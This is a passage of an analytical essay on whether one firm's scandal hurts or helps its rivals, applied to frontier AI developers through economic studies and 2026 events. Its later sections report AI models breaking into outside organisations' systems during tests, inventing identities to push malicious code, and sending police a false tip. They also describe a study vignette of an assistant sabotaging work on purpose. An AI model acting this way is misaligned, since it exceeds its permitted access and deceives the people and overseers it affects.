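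In another model, by Nocke and Strausz (2023) and summarised by Fleckinger and colleagues, one global player works with many local ones, such as a restaurant chain with its franchisees. When one restaurant serves a bad meal, customers can't tell whether to blame the chain's recipes or the local cook. They learn more about the chain from a pooled record of all the restaurants, so the chain has to take more care. Each franchisee has less reason to be careful, because its own mistakes hardly affect the record. Pooling is worthwhile if the effect on the chain is larger than the effect on the franchisees.

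Something similar could happen between an AI developer and the companies that build products on its model. If hospitals could see how often agents built on Alder's model made dangerous errors across all suppliers, Alder would find it harder to blame the suppliers. This would pool the records of Alder's customers without pooling Alder's reputation with Birch's.

### The least careful member

An industry's reputation for safety can be a weak-link good, a shared good whose level depends on the member that contributes least. A dyke is another example, because it protects a village only as well as its lowest stretch. When critics accused the European chlorine industry of being unsafe, its companies had to act together to restore trust, and one producer with a bad plant could undo what the others had achieved.

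Suppose outsiders judge our five AI developers by the lowest safety standard among them. Each step up in that lowest standard earns every developer $50 million, and taking the step costs each developer $30 million. If the others take the step, a developer that refuses saves $30 million but loses $50 million, so it has no reason to free ride. But a developer that takes the step alone spends $30 million and earns nothing, because the lowest standard stays the same. The five are in the same position as the two airlines that would each screen bags if the other did, and a binding promise to move together would be enough to get all five to take the step.

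Unequal costs make it harder to agree on a common step. If the step costs Elm $70 million, Elm refuses, and the other four have no reason to go ahead without it. Those four would gain $20 million each from a common step, or $80 million in all, and Elm needs only a little over $20 million to agree, so the four would be better off helping Elm.

Real reputations are seldom pure weak-link goods. Suppose Elm has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that discredits everyone, Alder has a 2% chance, and the others have none. The chance of at least one disaster is 11.8%. If Alder halves its own risk, the figure falls to 10.9%, so Alder's extra care still helps even though Elm is far more dangerous. Cutting Elm's risk by one percentage point would lower the figure by about as much and would probably cost less, because a careless firm has usually not taken the cheapest precautions.

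### One set of rules for unequal firms

Common rules are also hard to make credible when firms' costs differ widely. *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* (Evans and Guinnane, 2005) starts from the credit cooperatives of nineteenth-century Germany, small banks owned by their members. Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch led a mostly urban group and Friedrich-Wilhelm Raiffeisen a mostly rural one. Schulze-Delitzsch's group argued that the public saw all cooperatives as alike, so bad news about a Raiffeisen bank could hurt its own banks. It campaigned for compulsory audits, and an 1889 law required one every two years. Each group kept complaining that the other's low standards were damaging it.

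Evans and Guinnane ask whether a common auditor could convince customers that two such groups keep the same standard. In their model, customers can tell the groups apart but don't know what good quality costs either of them. The auditor can enforce any standard, but it works for the producers and can't commit itself to the one it announces. If good quality is expensive for one group, the auditor may quietly excuse that group from the standard. Customers know this, so announcing common rules isn't enough to persuade them.

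Customers will believe in a common standard only if the groups' costs of good quality are not too far apart and serving extra customers becomes cheaper as a firm's sales grow. The second condition matters because it gives each group more to gain from good service when the other provides it. Suppose good service is worth 10 to a customer, and a firm pays 4 to serve each customer until it has reached three-quarters of its market, after which the rest cost nothing. If the urban banks provide good service and customers believe in a common standard, some of their customers will later try a rural bank. The rural bank is then busy enough to serve one more returning customer at no extra cost, so it earns 10 from winning that customer back. If the urban banks provide bad service, their customers stay away from rural banks too, and a returning customer brings in only 6. If the cost per customer were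 constant, a group's gain from good service would not depend on the other group's service, and there would be no common reputation.

Small groups and groups with high costs gain the most from credible common rules. A small group has less influence over the standard and may get one that is too strict for it, but it does even worse without common rules. This suggests that smaller AI developers might favour joint standards more than the leaders do, and that the leaders would have the most say in writing them.

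Evans and Guinnane also question the cooperatives' complaint. If the two groups' costs are unrelated and customers know which group they are dealing with, bad service at one gives them no reason to expect it at the other. One group's bad service can harm the other's reputation only if the groups share something customers can't see, as AI developers probably do in their training methods.

### A trust game in the laboratory

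Most of these models don't show whether people respond more to a group's record or to the threat of punishment from inside the group. Kimbrough and Rubin (2015), in *Sustaining Group Reputation*, separated the two in an experiment. They divided participants into groups and had them play a trust game, in which one player can entrust money to another, who may return a fair share of the gains or keep too much. Partners changed at random each round, and players knew only their partner's group.

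Kimbrough and Rubin compared play with and without two arrangements, separately and combined. In one, players shared information about their dealings with members of the other groups. In the other, members of a group could punish each other.

When players shared information, groups whose members had behaved well early on made more from later exchanges, and groups whose members had behaved badly made less. Shared information could therefore entrench distrust as well as trust, much as in Tirole's model. The possibility of punishment discouraged bad behaviour on its own, although players seldom punished anyone. Shared information and the threat of punishment worked best together, because the threat led players to cooperate early and shared information then made that cooperation profitable.

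The experiment suggests that publicising AI developers' failures without any way to discipline them could make matters worse if the industry's early record is bad. But it is weak evidence about companies, because the experimenters gave players the power to punish, while an industry has to create that power and persuade its strongest members to accept it. Players in a laboratory also have far less to lose than a company that delays a product worth billions.

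### What AI developers would need

These studies point to four conditions under which a shared reputation is likely to make firms more careful: firms can see how carefully the others work, they can exclude a careless one, they face similar costs of taking care, and they can compensate members that lose by cooperating. No single model requires all four, and a group can make up for weakness on one condition by doing well on another.

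Firms need to see more of each other's conduct than the public does, or they will learn of a rival's carelessness only after an accident. For now, AI developers meet this condition only in part. They can test each other's released models and hire each other's staff, but they can't normally inspect how a rival trains a model or uses it before release. The external auditor that the White House announced for signers of its AI accord could close part of this gap if the other developers learn what it finds.

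AI developers come closest to failing the condition of exclusion. *Banks' Reputation Commons* argues that an industry can overcome the problem of a shared reputation if its self-regulation includes effective sanctions and exclusion. A grower expelled from the Champagne label can no longer call its wine Champagne, but a developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum could go on selling AI, and a hospital alarmed by that developer's accidents would still worry about everyone else's models. Expulsion would matter only if it deprived a developer of something it needed, such as customers who insist on certified models.

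Some precautions cost developers similar amounts, while the costs of others vary widely. Any frontier developer can afford to test a model before release, although a two-month delay may hurt a company that depends on its models for revenue more than one with a large older business. Rules about what happens after release affect developers more unevenly. A company that runs its models on its own computers can watch for misuse and switch a model off, but one that lets people download its models gives up most of that control and would have to change its business to comply. Common rules on testing are therefore more plausible than common rules on monitoring users.

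Compensation is awkward in practice because the careful developers would have to pay the careless ones to improve, which would be hard to explain to shareholders and might reward a firm for being dangerous. A joint fund that paid for every member's safety tests would be easier to defend. But the main burden of caution is often delay, which such a fund would not cover, and an antitrust regulator could easily mistake a payment to hold back a model for a payment not to compete.

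## Outside AI, does one firm's scandal hurt its rivals or help them?

The optimistic argument for self-regulation starts from the premise that one firm's accident hurts its rivals, so it fails if rivals usually gain. Economists studying other industries have found both losses and gains among rivals, sometimes from the same scandal. In the most careful studies, of cars, milk and toys, firms that had done nothing wrong lost a lot of sales. But customers didn't abandon whole industries indiscriminately, and some competitors gained business.

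### German cars after Volkswagen

In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) studied how the scandal affected the other German carmakers. They compared the change in those firms' US sales with the change at carmakers from other countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that hit all carmakers equally, such as a weak economy. They also used a model of how buyers choose between cars. They estimated that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on the other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

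The second figure is the gap between actual sales and what the model estimates the firms would have sold without the scandal, so it doesn't mean that dealers' sales fell by a third. In an earlier draft, Bachmann and colleagues put the loss for BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart much lower, at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

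The draft's figures work out at about $50,000 a car, so $2,057 is only 4% of what a buyer pays. If such a small fall in perceived value can cut a firm's sales by a third, many buyers must already have been close to choosing another make, since a slight doubt does more damage when customers have a good alternative.

The draft also separates three effects that a simple count of sales would combine. Most of the loss came from damage to the German makers' shared reputation. Buyers also moved away from diesel engines, which hurt the other German firms because they sold diesels too. Some people who would have bought a Volkswagen bought a BMW or a Mercedes instead, but this gain for rivals was smaller than the harm that spilled over to them.

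### Milk that inspectors had cleared

The 2008 scandal in the Chinese dairy industry involved melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk look richer in protein when a laboratory tests it. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined customs records with the government's inspection reports, so they could tell which exporters had sold contaminated products. Those firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the national trend for industry. The spillover on firms without contaminated products was 64% as large, which implies a fall of roughly half. (When Bai and colleagues published the study in 2022, their summary called the spillovers "sizable" and left these two figures out.)

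Dairy firms that inspectors had cleared did no better abroad than firms that nobody had inspected. One likely reason is that few foreign buyers knew which firms had been cleared. Chinese newspapers usually printed the full list of contaminated firms, while foreign ones usually reported the scandal without it. That would fit Bai and colleagues' finding that the spillover was smaller in countries where people had better information about who was involved. New firms suffered more than established ones, presumably because buyers had less of a record to judge them by.

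Some governments banned Chinese dairy products, which would have cut exports whatever consumers thought. The main pattern holds without the countries that imposed bans, so bans alone can't explain it. But an importer may have dropped a Chinese supplier to avoid trouble with its own regulator, without believing that the milk was bad.

In China itself, parents turned to imported infant formula. Foreign dairies sold the same kind of product to the same customers, but they gained from the scandal because buyers saw the problem as Chinese.

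### Thomas and Dora

The American toy recalls of 2007 are a messier experiment than the Volkswagen case, but they show more clearly why a scandal can hurt one rival and help another. Most of the recalls concerned lead in toys made in China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) counts 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, up from 152 the year before. (The version published in 2012 gives 212 for 2007.) Shops had already stopped selling 78% of the recalled toys, so any later fall in sales must have come from parents drawing conclusions about toys that nobody had recalled.

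Freedman and colleagues used monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007 to compare each maker's Christmas season with its earlier ones. Makers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys in 2007 than in 2005. This comparison is weaker than the one for Volkswagen because there was no group of toymakers that the recalls couldn't have affected. Anything else that made 2007 a bad Christmas for toys would look like spillover. They point out that book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43%, which makes a general slump less likely but doesn't rule out a poor year for toys. Sales also fell less in dollars than in units, because parents bought fewer but more expensive toys.

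Firms with no recalls sometimes lost more sales than firms with many. Mattel had 12 recalls, yet its Christmas sales fell by 18% from the year before, compared with 25% for the whole market (both numbers are adjusted for how well sales had started the year). Tomy had no recalls, but its sales fell by more than the average. Mattel probably did better because it sold many kinds of toys, so a parent who avoided its toy figures could buy something else from Mattel, perhaps without knowing who made it. Tomy depended heavily on preschool vehicles, and one of the year's best-known recalls was of toy trains.

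RC2, a manufacturer that held a licence for Thomas the Tank Engine, recalled 1.5 million wooden trains and accessories in June and another 200,000 in September. Other companies' sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 42.9%, about twice the fall for toys unrelated to RC2, Thomas or trains. But when Mattel recalled 967,000 toys in August, many of them figures of the cartoon character Dora the Explorer, other companies' sales of Dora toys rose by more than 40%. Those toys were all of different kinds from the recalled figures.

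Most Thomas toys are trains or things that go with trains, so a parent who heard about the recall had good reason to worry about another company's Thomas engine, or might have forgotten which ones were affected. Dora appeared on umbrellas, a toy kitchen and electronic learning games, so a child who wanted Dora could have her in a form that seemed safe. The numbers in these two cases were too small for Freedman and colleagues to test statistically, and Dora's other toys might have been gaining popularity anyway. But they cite older research on car recalls that found much the same thing. After a recall, demand fell for cars of a similar size from other manufacturers, but not for the same manufacturer's other cars.

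### Rivals on the same route

Air crashes help separate the two effects, because airlines compete on some routes and not on others. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (1998), Bosch, Eckard and Singal sorted the other airlines by how far their routes overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. All of them can lose passengers who decide not to fly, but only airlines with many of the same routes can pick up passengers who no longer trust the one that crashed. Consistent with this, the share prices of airlines with more overlap did better after a crash, while airlines with little overlap tended to lose value.

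Naumovska and Lavie (2021) studied the same tension in *When an Industry Peer Is Accused of Financial Misconduct*. They distinguish a stigma effect, in which investors may suspect similar companies of the same false accounting, from a competition effect, in which investors may expect those companies to win the accused firm's customers. A close competitor is exposed to both effects because it most resembles the accused firm and is best placed to take its business, so the two can nearly cancel out in its share price.

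This helps explain why the airline and toy results differ. Another company's Thomas trains lost customers, while a rival airline on the same route gained them, even though both were close substitutes for the product that failed. The difference is whether the substitute seems to carry the same danger. Passengers can blame a crash on one airline's maintenance or pilots, but parents had no similar reason to think that another company's Thomas trains came from a more careful factory.

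### What decides whether rivals lose or gain

Rivals that resemble the culprit can therefore gain because they serve the same need, or lose because they seem to share the cause of the failure. Outsiders usually know little about causes, so they judge by visible traits such as nationality or type of product. German carmakers had benefited for decades from the reputation of German engineering, which probably made it easier to group them together when one of them cheated.

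When customers can switch easily, a scandal can help or hurt rivals, because customers are quicker to leave both the culprit and any rival they doubt. Where they go depends on which alternatives look safe. Buyers who distrusted German cars could choose Japanese or American ones, but parents who distrusted Chinese toys had few alternatives, because nearly all infant and preschool toys sold in the United States came from China. In a Harris poll in October 2007, 45% of American adults said they would avoid Chinese toys. But Freedman and colleagues found that parents bought fewer toys rather than switching to toys made elsewhere, whose share of purchases was at the low end of its usual range of 2.5% to 4.9%.

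The cause of a failure helps customers judge whether other firms have the same problem. Volkswagen's deception came from decisions inside one company, which by itself should have helped BMW. But the cheating also suggested that clean diesels might be harder to build than the industry claimed, which gave customers reason to distrust diesel cars in general. Lead paint in toys pointed to a production method that almost every toymaker used.

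The effect of severity is harder to assess from these studies. A worse accident gives customers more reason to leave the culprit but also more reason to doubt its rivals, so it could strengthen either effect. Freedman and colleagues measured newspaper coverage, which is related to severity but isn't a direct measure of it. When a recall led to more than 100 articles within a month, the maker's own sales of that kind of toy fell by roughly a third, while recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect. But all the recalls with more than 100 articles were Mattel's, so parents may have been reacting to the publicity, the seriousness of the danger or the company.

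### Denials that nobody asked for

*When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports experiments in which people read about a scandal at one brand and then judged others. The scandal was more likely to damage opinions of the whole category when the brand at fault was typical of it. It was more likely to damage a particular competitor when people saw that competitor as similar to the brand at fault in the respect the scandal concerned. A firm that fears such spillover will be tempted to announce that its own products are safe.

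A denial from the competitor helped when people already suspected it. When they didn't, the denial made them think worse of the competitor than if it had kept quiet, presumably because it suggested a connection they hadn't made themselves. Suppose Birch writes to its hospitals, "Our agent has never overwritten an allergy record." A hospital that was already worried is somewhat reassured, while one that regarded the accident as Alder's problem begins to wonder why Birch felt the need to write.

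Birch will therefore want to know what its customers already think, which will vary from one to another. A private answer to those who ask is safer than a press release to everyone. However, the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a short text, and a hospital renewing a contract will have read more. The dairies also show that a true assurance can fail because buyers never hear of the inspectors' findings, or because they doubt inspectors from the same country as the scandal.

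### What share prices can and can't show

Many studies of spillover use share prices because every listed company has them and they react to news within minutes. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, use this to predict their return for the days around an event, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted returns as the event's effect. The method works best when the event is a single, surprising piece of news released on a known day.

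The toy recalls came one after another in 2007. From its peak on 22 May to the end of the year, an index of toymakers with recalls lost 25.6% of its value, while an index of those without lost 7.6%. But when Freedman and colleagues looked at the days around each recall, the average effect on the recalling firm's own shares was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors seem to have lowered their opinion of the industry gradually, a change that an event study of individual announcements will largely miss.

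Separating one firm's news from another's was even harder, because 23 of the 25 recalls in the sample from 2004 to 2007 had another recall within the 21-day window around them. Only one recall, Mattel's on 2 August 2007, came with a significant fall in competitors' shares. RC2 announced lower earnings than investors had expected on that same day, so the fall is not clear evidence of spillover from the recall.

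Even a clearly measured fall in competitors' share prices would not show that they had lost reputation. Investors may expect customers to distrust the competitors, or they may expect a costly new law. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 after the toy recalls, and Freedman and colleagues say they can't tell the two expectations apart. Research on chemical accidents has the same problem. Both kinds of loss matter to a company deciding how much to spend on a rival's safety, but they have different remedies. Better information can restore customers' trust in a careful firm, but a new law usually binds careful firms too.

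Investors can also be wrong about customers. Borenstein and Zimmerman, cited by Freedman and colleagues, found that an air crash had little or no effect on demand. The gains and losses in airline shares may therefore reflect expected shifts in traffic that never happened. Sales figures are better evidence of what customers believe, so the estimates for cars, milk and toys carry more weight here than the airline results. However, sales can also fall because a government has banned the product.

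### A few famous firms with one technology

None of these industries closely resembles frontier AI, where a few well-known companies use similar training methods and customers can switch between their products fairly easily. Having so few firms makes rivals more likely to gain, because each picks up a larger share of the customers who leave. If all forty hospitals that leave Alder still want an agent, Birch gains twenty and comes out ahead as long as fewer than twenty of its own leave in alarm. If there were forty rivals instead of two, each would gain one hospital, and losing two of its own would leave it worse off.

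A scandal is also more likely to help rivals when the firm at fault is well known, because customers know whom to blame. A hospital's managers would hear that the agent was Alder's, whereas many foreign buyers of Chinese milk never saw the list of firms whose milk was contaminated. When a failure looks specific to one developer, such as a stolen password or an employee switching off a safeguard, the other developers should usually expect to gain.

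The shared technology works against Birch. If Alder's agent overwrote the records because of something in how such models learn, a sensible hospital would ask whether Birch's agent could do the same. Fewer of Alder's former customers would then want another agent, and more of Birch's would want to leave. Suppose only ten of the forty still want one. Birch then gains five hospitals, and it loses overall if more than five of its own switch their agents off. Birch's gain could become a loss within days if people changed their minds about what caused the accident.

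The toy cases suggest that a scandal would hurt products with the same use, even those from rivals, more than the company's other products. After the allergy records were lost, Birch's hospital agent might suffer more than Alder's own coding tool. Developers that sell many kinds of product would then have some protection, as Mattel did, while a small company that sold only medical agents would be in Tomy's position. The comparison could fail because most business customers know whose model they are paying for, whereas few parents knew that a Fisher-Price toy came from Mattel. If customers also know that one model runs all of a developer's products, they would have reason to distrust the coding tool as well.

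The optimists' spillover premise is therefore more plausible for some failures than for others. Developers have a commercial reason to work together on dangers that come from their common methods, especially those that would make customers give up a whole use of AI. They have much less reason to help a competitor with problems of its own, such as poor password security. Because outsiders often can't tell which kind of failure they are looking at, the firm at fault has a reason to blame the technology, while its rivals have a reason to blame the firm's carelessness.

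## Is one AI developer's failure held against the others?

When an AI system causes harm, outsiders can blame the company that built it or conclude that AI itself is dangerous. In experiments, people who read about one AI's misconduct became more suspicious of AI in general. Events in 2026 are harder to interpret because four leading developers disclosed similar accidents within a few months, leaving few blameless rivals to study.

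### An assistant called Ezal

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether people hold one AI's bad behaviour against others. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, described to some as a chatbot and to others as a human. In one version, the assistant followed the usual procedure for downloading software. In the other, it deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues' work suffered. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, for example by breaking the law against orders. They answered the same questions about chatbot assistants in general, or human assistants in general if theirs was human.

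The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but gave the assistant a name, Ezal, which earlier participants had found neither very human nor very robotic. This time the questions were about AIs in general and humans in general. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher means more likely to act immorally, were:

| Who participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct |
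|---|---|---|
| The chatbot assistant | 2.63 | 4.53 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Ezal, as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Ezal, as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, misconduct raised suspicion of chatbots in general by 1.19 points, nearly two-thirds of the rise for the chatbot that had misbehaved. Suspicion of human assistants in general also rose, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, people who read about an AI Ezal thought worse of AIs in general, while those who read about a human Ezal thought no worse of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people know how much humans vary but think AIs are very similar to one another.

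A name was therefore not enough to remove the spillover. It may still have reduced it, because opinion of AIs in general moved only about two-fifths as much as opinion of Ezal. But the second experiment also widened the group from chatbot assistants to all AIs and asked every participant about both humans and AIs, so the effect of the name can't be separated from those of the other two changes. The spillover was also much weaker in participants' expectations that AIs would behave well, which fell only from 4.95 to 4.73.

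A bigger obstacle to applying these results to companies is that participants were told the assistant's name, Ezal, but not who had built it. To test whether Birch would suffer for Alder's accident, an experimenter would have to tell participants that Alder made the AI at fault and then ask about Birch's. Participants also answered right after reading an invented story, and the study excluded about 18% of recruits because they were wrong about whether the assistant was a human or an AI. Those who remained were probably more attentive than most people who see a headline about an AI accident.

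### From Arkansas to Kentucky

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested the question more directly by asking people about a second AI system that had done nothing wrong. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, all on government use of AI. One was based on a real case in Arkansas, where a disabled woman's home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky would make a mistake. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

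People with a background in computing or high technology made the same distinction (5.30 against 4.78). In another experiment, participants who scored higher on a 16-question test of AI knowledge were no less inclined to generalise. The participants who were most uneasy about new technology generalised most.

As in the Ezal experiments, the likely explanation is that people think AI systems are alike. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms to each other at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people at 4.46. Longoni and colleagues then told some participants that states buy their algorithms from different contractors and that the algorithms have little in common. The rating of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, and the gap between algorithms and people was no longer statistically significant. Human oversight had an even larger effect. Participants rated an algorithm that made the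 final decision at 5.39, but one that only assisted a human decision-maker at 4.30.

These experiments compare an algorithm's failure with a person's and have no condition without a failure. A rating above 5 therefore doesn't show how much the Arkansas story changed participants' minds, since they may have expected Kentucky's algorithm to make mistakes anyway. The Ezal experiments give a better idea of the size of the spillover, because some participants read about ordinary conduct. The government experiments are more useful for showing what reduces the spillover.

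The experiments also don't measure what rivals gain from a developer's failure. People who need disability benefits can't apply to a competing state, so they must apply to their own or go without. Those who had read about an algorithm's failure were slightly less willing to apply if their own state used one. A hospital that stops trusting Alder can buy from Birch, so some of the suspicion these experiments measure might send business to a competitor.

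If the results carry over to AI developers, a careful developer could protect itself by explaining how its system differs from the one that failed. That would be harder for Birch than for Kentucky's contractor. Frontier developers train their models by similar methods, and customers have less reason to believe a company with something to sell than a researcher with nothing at stake. Human oversight made participants judge the second system separately, but it is harder to promise as customers give agents more freedom to act, as when a hospital lets an agent update records without approval.

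Longoni and colleagues mention one case from outside government. The retailer Best Buy hired a company whose algorithm wrongly stopped many customers from returning goods. The resulting class action also targeted other companies that had automated their refunds. Those companies may have made the same mistakes, so this isn't clear evidence of spillover, but it shows that lawyers as well as customers may treat one failure as a reason to look at similar systems elsewhere.

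### A machine's failure or a company's

In a further experiment, Longoni and colleagues told 299 people about errors in calculating unemployment benefits and attributed the errors to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to make the same errors. The average ratings were 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. Participants generalised less from the brand's failure than from the algorithm's, apparently because they thought people had made most of the brand's decisions.

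The experiment supports the idea that an accident harms rivals more when people blame the technology than when they blame the company. But it didn't test brands that sell algorithms, as AI developers do.

The public heard both explanations in 2026. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that industry critics blamed many of the year's incidents on the companies' poor security, and that the agents' abilities raised fears that AI could pursue its own goals.

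Polls about several named developers could show how much the public distinguishes between them. If people trusted one developer much more than another, that would be evidence against a shared reputation. Similar scores would be harder to interpret, because people who know little about any of the companies may give them all the same score. The most informative polls would cover every developer and be taken shortly before and after an accident at one of them.

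Evidence of general hostility to AI can't replace such a poll. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that the document would describe the public's antipathy towards AI and data centres as a key risk. Gizmodo also noted that politicians in both American parties increasingly campaign against AI. Some of that hostility concerns the land, water and electricity that data centres use, and it affects all developers even if none of them has an accident.

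### Four developers with the same problem

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's and Google's models each got into three organisations, and Meta's got into one company. The Associated Press also reports that one of Anthropic's models invented identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, that another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that held health statistics.

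This is a poor test of whether one developer's failure hurts the others, because all four of these developers had failed by late September. A bank that lost confidence in Google in October might have been reacting to OpenAI's agents or to Google's own. The clearest test would be the nine days between 21 July, when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed its own breaches. But few businesses could replace an AI supplier that quickly, and waiting for more information would have been sensible.

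The incidents offer some evidence about whether it is reasonable to judge one developer by another. Anyone who concluded from the Hugging Face attack that other developers' models might have done something similar would have been right about Anthropic, Meta and Google. The cases were also linked in a way that outsiders could not have seen. Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke out. Its spokesperson said that Meta's case involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed.

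In the first section's terms, this was a justified inference from similar practices. A developer that had arranged its tests differently would have deserved more confidence, but customers would have had trouble identifying it, because they would have needed to know who ran each company's tests and how the test systems connected to the internet.

### Blaming one developer, making rules for all

Governments sometimes blamed a single developer. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach of the health statistics website himself after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He knew that OpenAI was responsible and complained that it had taken too long to reveal the breach.

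OpenAI's record also drew suspicion to it, rather than to the industry as a whole, in a case where the culprit was unknown. The research laboratory Transluce found that AI agents had made crude attempts to hack a Canadian government website. It could not confidently trace the attempts to OpenAI, but considered them consistent with the behaviour of agents it had recently linked to the company. Canadian officials reviewed the findings, and the government saw no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. OpenAI said it was in contact with the officials.

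American authorities have tended to deal with developers together. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed the agency was investigating several AI laboratories. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it. That makes the investigation weaker evidence of spillover than one prompted by the attack would be.

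The White House's AI accord is a better example of companies being treated alike. Two of its signatories, SpaceX and Nvidia, don't appear in the Associated Press's list of incidents, but neither got a more lenient timetable. The breaches may not have been the reason for the accord, however.

Even a government that can tell developers apart has a reason to make common rules. If Australia later decided that AI agents need a licence to use government websites, it would probably apply the requirement to every developer, because a rule that applied only to OpenAI wouldn't cover other companies' agents.

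### Did customers care?

Anthropic had more revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when it and OpenAI disclosed their first breaches, than in the previous six months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Taken alone, these figures seem to show that the breaches did Anthropic no harm.

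Revenue grew much more slowly, however, once the breaches became public. Third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than second-quarter revenue, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue had therefore more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. Someone could cite the slowdown as evidence of reputational damage, or the $5 billion increase in the third quarter as evidence of indifference.

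Neither would have good grounds. thezvi attributes the slower growth to other causes: users disliked several of Anthropic's recent models, OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and Anthropic's data retention rules made its Fable model less attractive. Demand may also be lower in summer. Any of these could have reduced sales even if no customers were worried about safety.

OpenAI's performance is a little more informative. thezvi judges that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI, whose agents had caused the most famous breach of the year. If customers had mainly been punishing the developer they thought least safe, OpenAI should have lost ground. More likely, customers cared more about which model worked best. The breach could still have had a smaller reputational effect, since OpenAI might have gained even more without it.

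Fast growth can hide a large loss of revenue. Suppose a developer's revenue was going to double in three months, but an accident at another developer makes customers spend a quarter less than they would have. Revenue still rises by 50%, so the accident appears to have done no harm. The study of German carmakers dealt with this problem by comparing them with carmakers from other countries. Frontier AI has no similar comparison group, because all the leading American developers were exposed to the same news and most had incidents of their own.

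Comparing products might work better. If the breaches made customers nervous, sales of agents that can use the internet should have slowed more than sales of chatbots that only answer questions. This comparison would separate worry about autonomous AI from changes in demand for AI generally, as long as no developer released a much better agent or chatbot at the same time.

The breaches were also a mild test of customers' loyalty, because most of the victims were outside organisations and the developers' paying customers had little direct reason to leave. A bank that uses Claude to write software loses nothing when a test version of Claude breaks into somebody else's computer. In the example from the first section, Alder's agent damages the customer's own records and patients die, and sales figures from 2026 are weak evidence of how hospitals would react to that.

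### What developers tell investors

Share prices can't show whether investors held one developer's breach against the others. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the breaches came to light. Google and Meta did, but their large advertising businesses would hide a small change in what investors thought of their AI models. Anthropic's high valuation when it went public shows that investors had not given up on the industry, but not how much more they would have paid if no breaches had come to light that summer.

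Prospectuses show more directly what companies expect. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry, which is the clearest sign that a developer fears spillover. But it also contains several warnings about Anthropic's own reputation. According to NDTV Profit, the company said that its brand and business could suffer if it failed to manage safety risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the risk factors also include the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic evidently expects its own failures to harm it in ways that other developers' failures would not.

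Anthropic markets itself to business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, as Boston 25 News notes. A customer who pays for that assurance will be especially disappointed by an accident at Anthropic, but may see an accident at OpenAI as a reason to switch to Anthropic.

OpenAI gave investors a list of risks in March 2026. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* mentions OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, a possible conflict that would interrupt chip supplies from Taiwan, and lawsuits, including some over suicides allegedly connected with ChatGPT. It mentions no warning about accidents at other developers. This is only slight evidence that OpenAI worried less than Anthropic did about spillover, because Mint reported just some of the risks and OpenAI's list came out before the breaches. Anthropic filed its prospectus after the breaches and cited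 them as an example of what could go wrong.

The length of Anthropic's list, more than twice SpaceX's 38 pages, is also less revealing than it looks. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public routinely list many risks.

In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says a failure by an AI agent could hurt Anthropic's investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. Legal liability is the least likely of these to spread to other developers, because courts normally make the company at fault pay damages.

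### Where the reputation is shared

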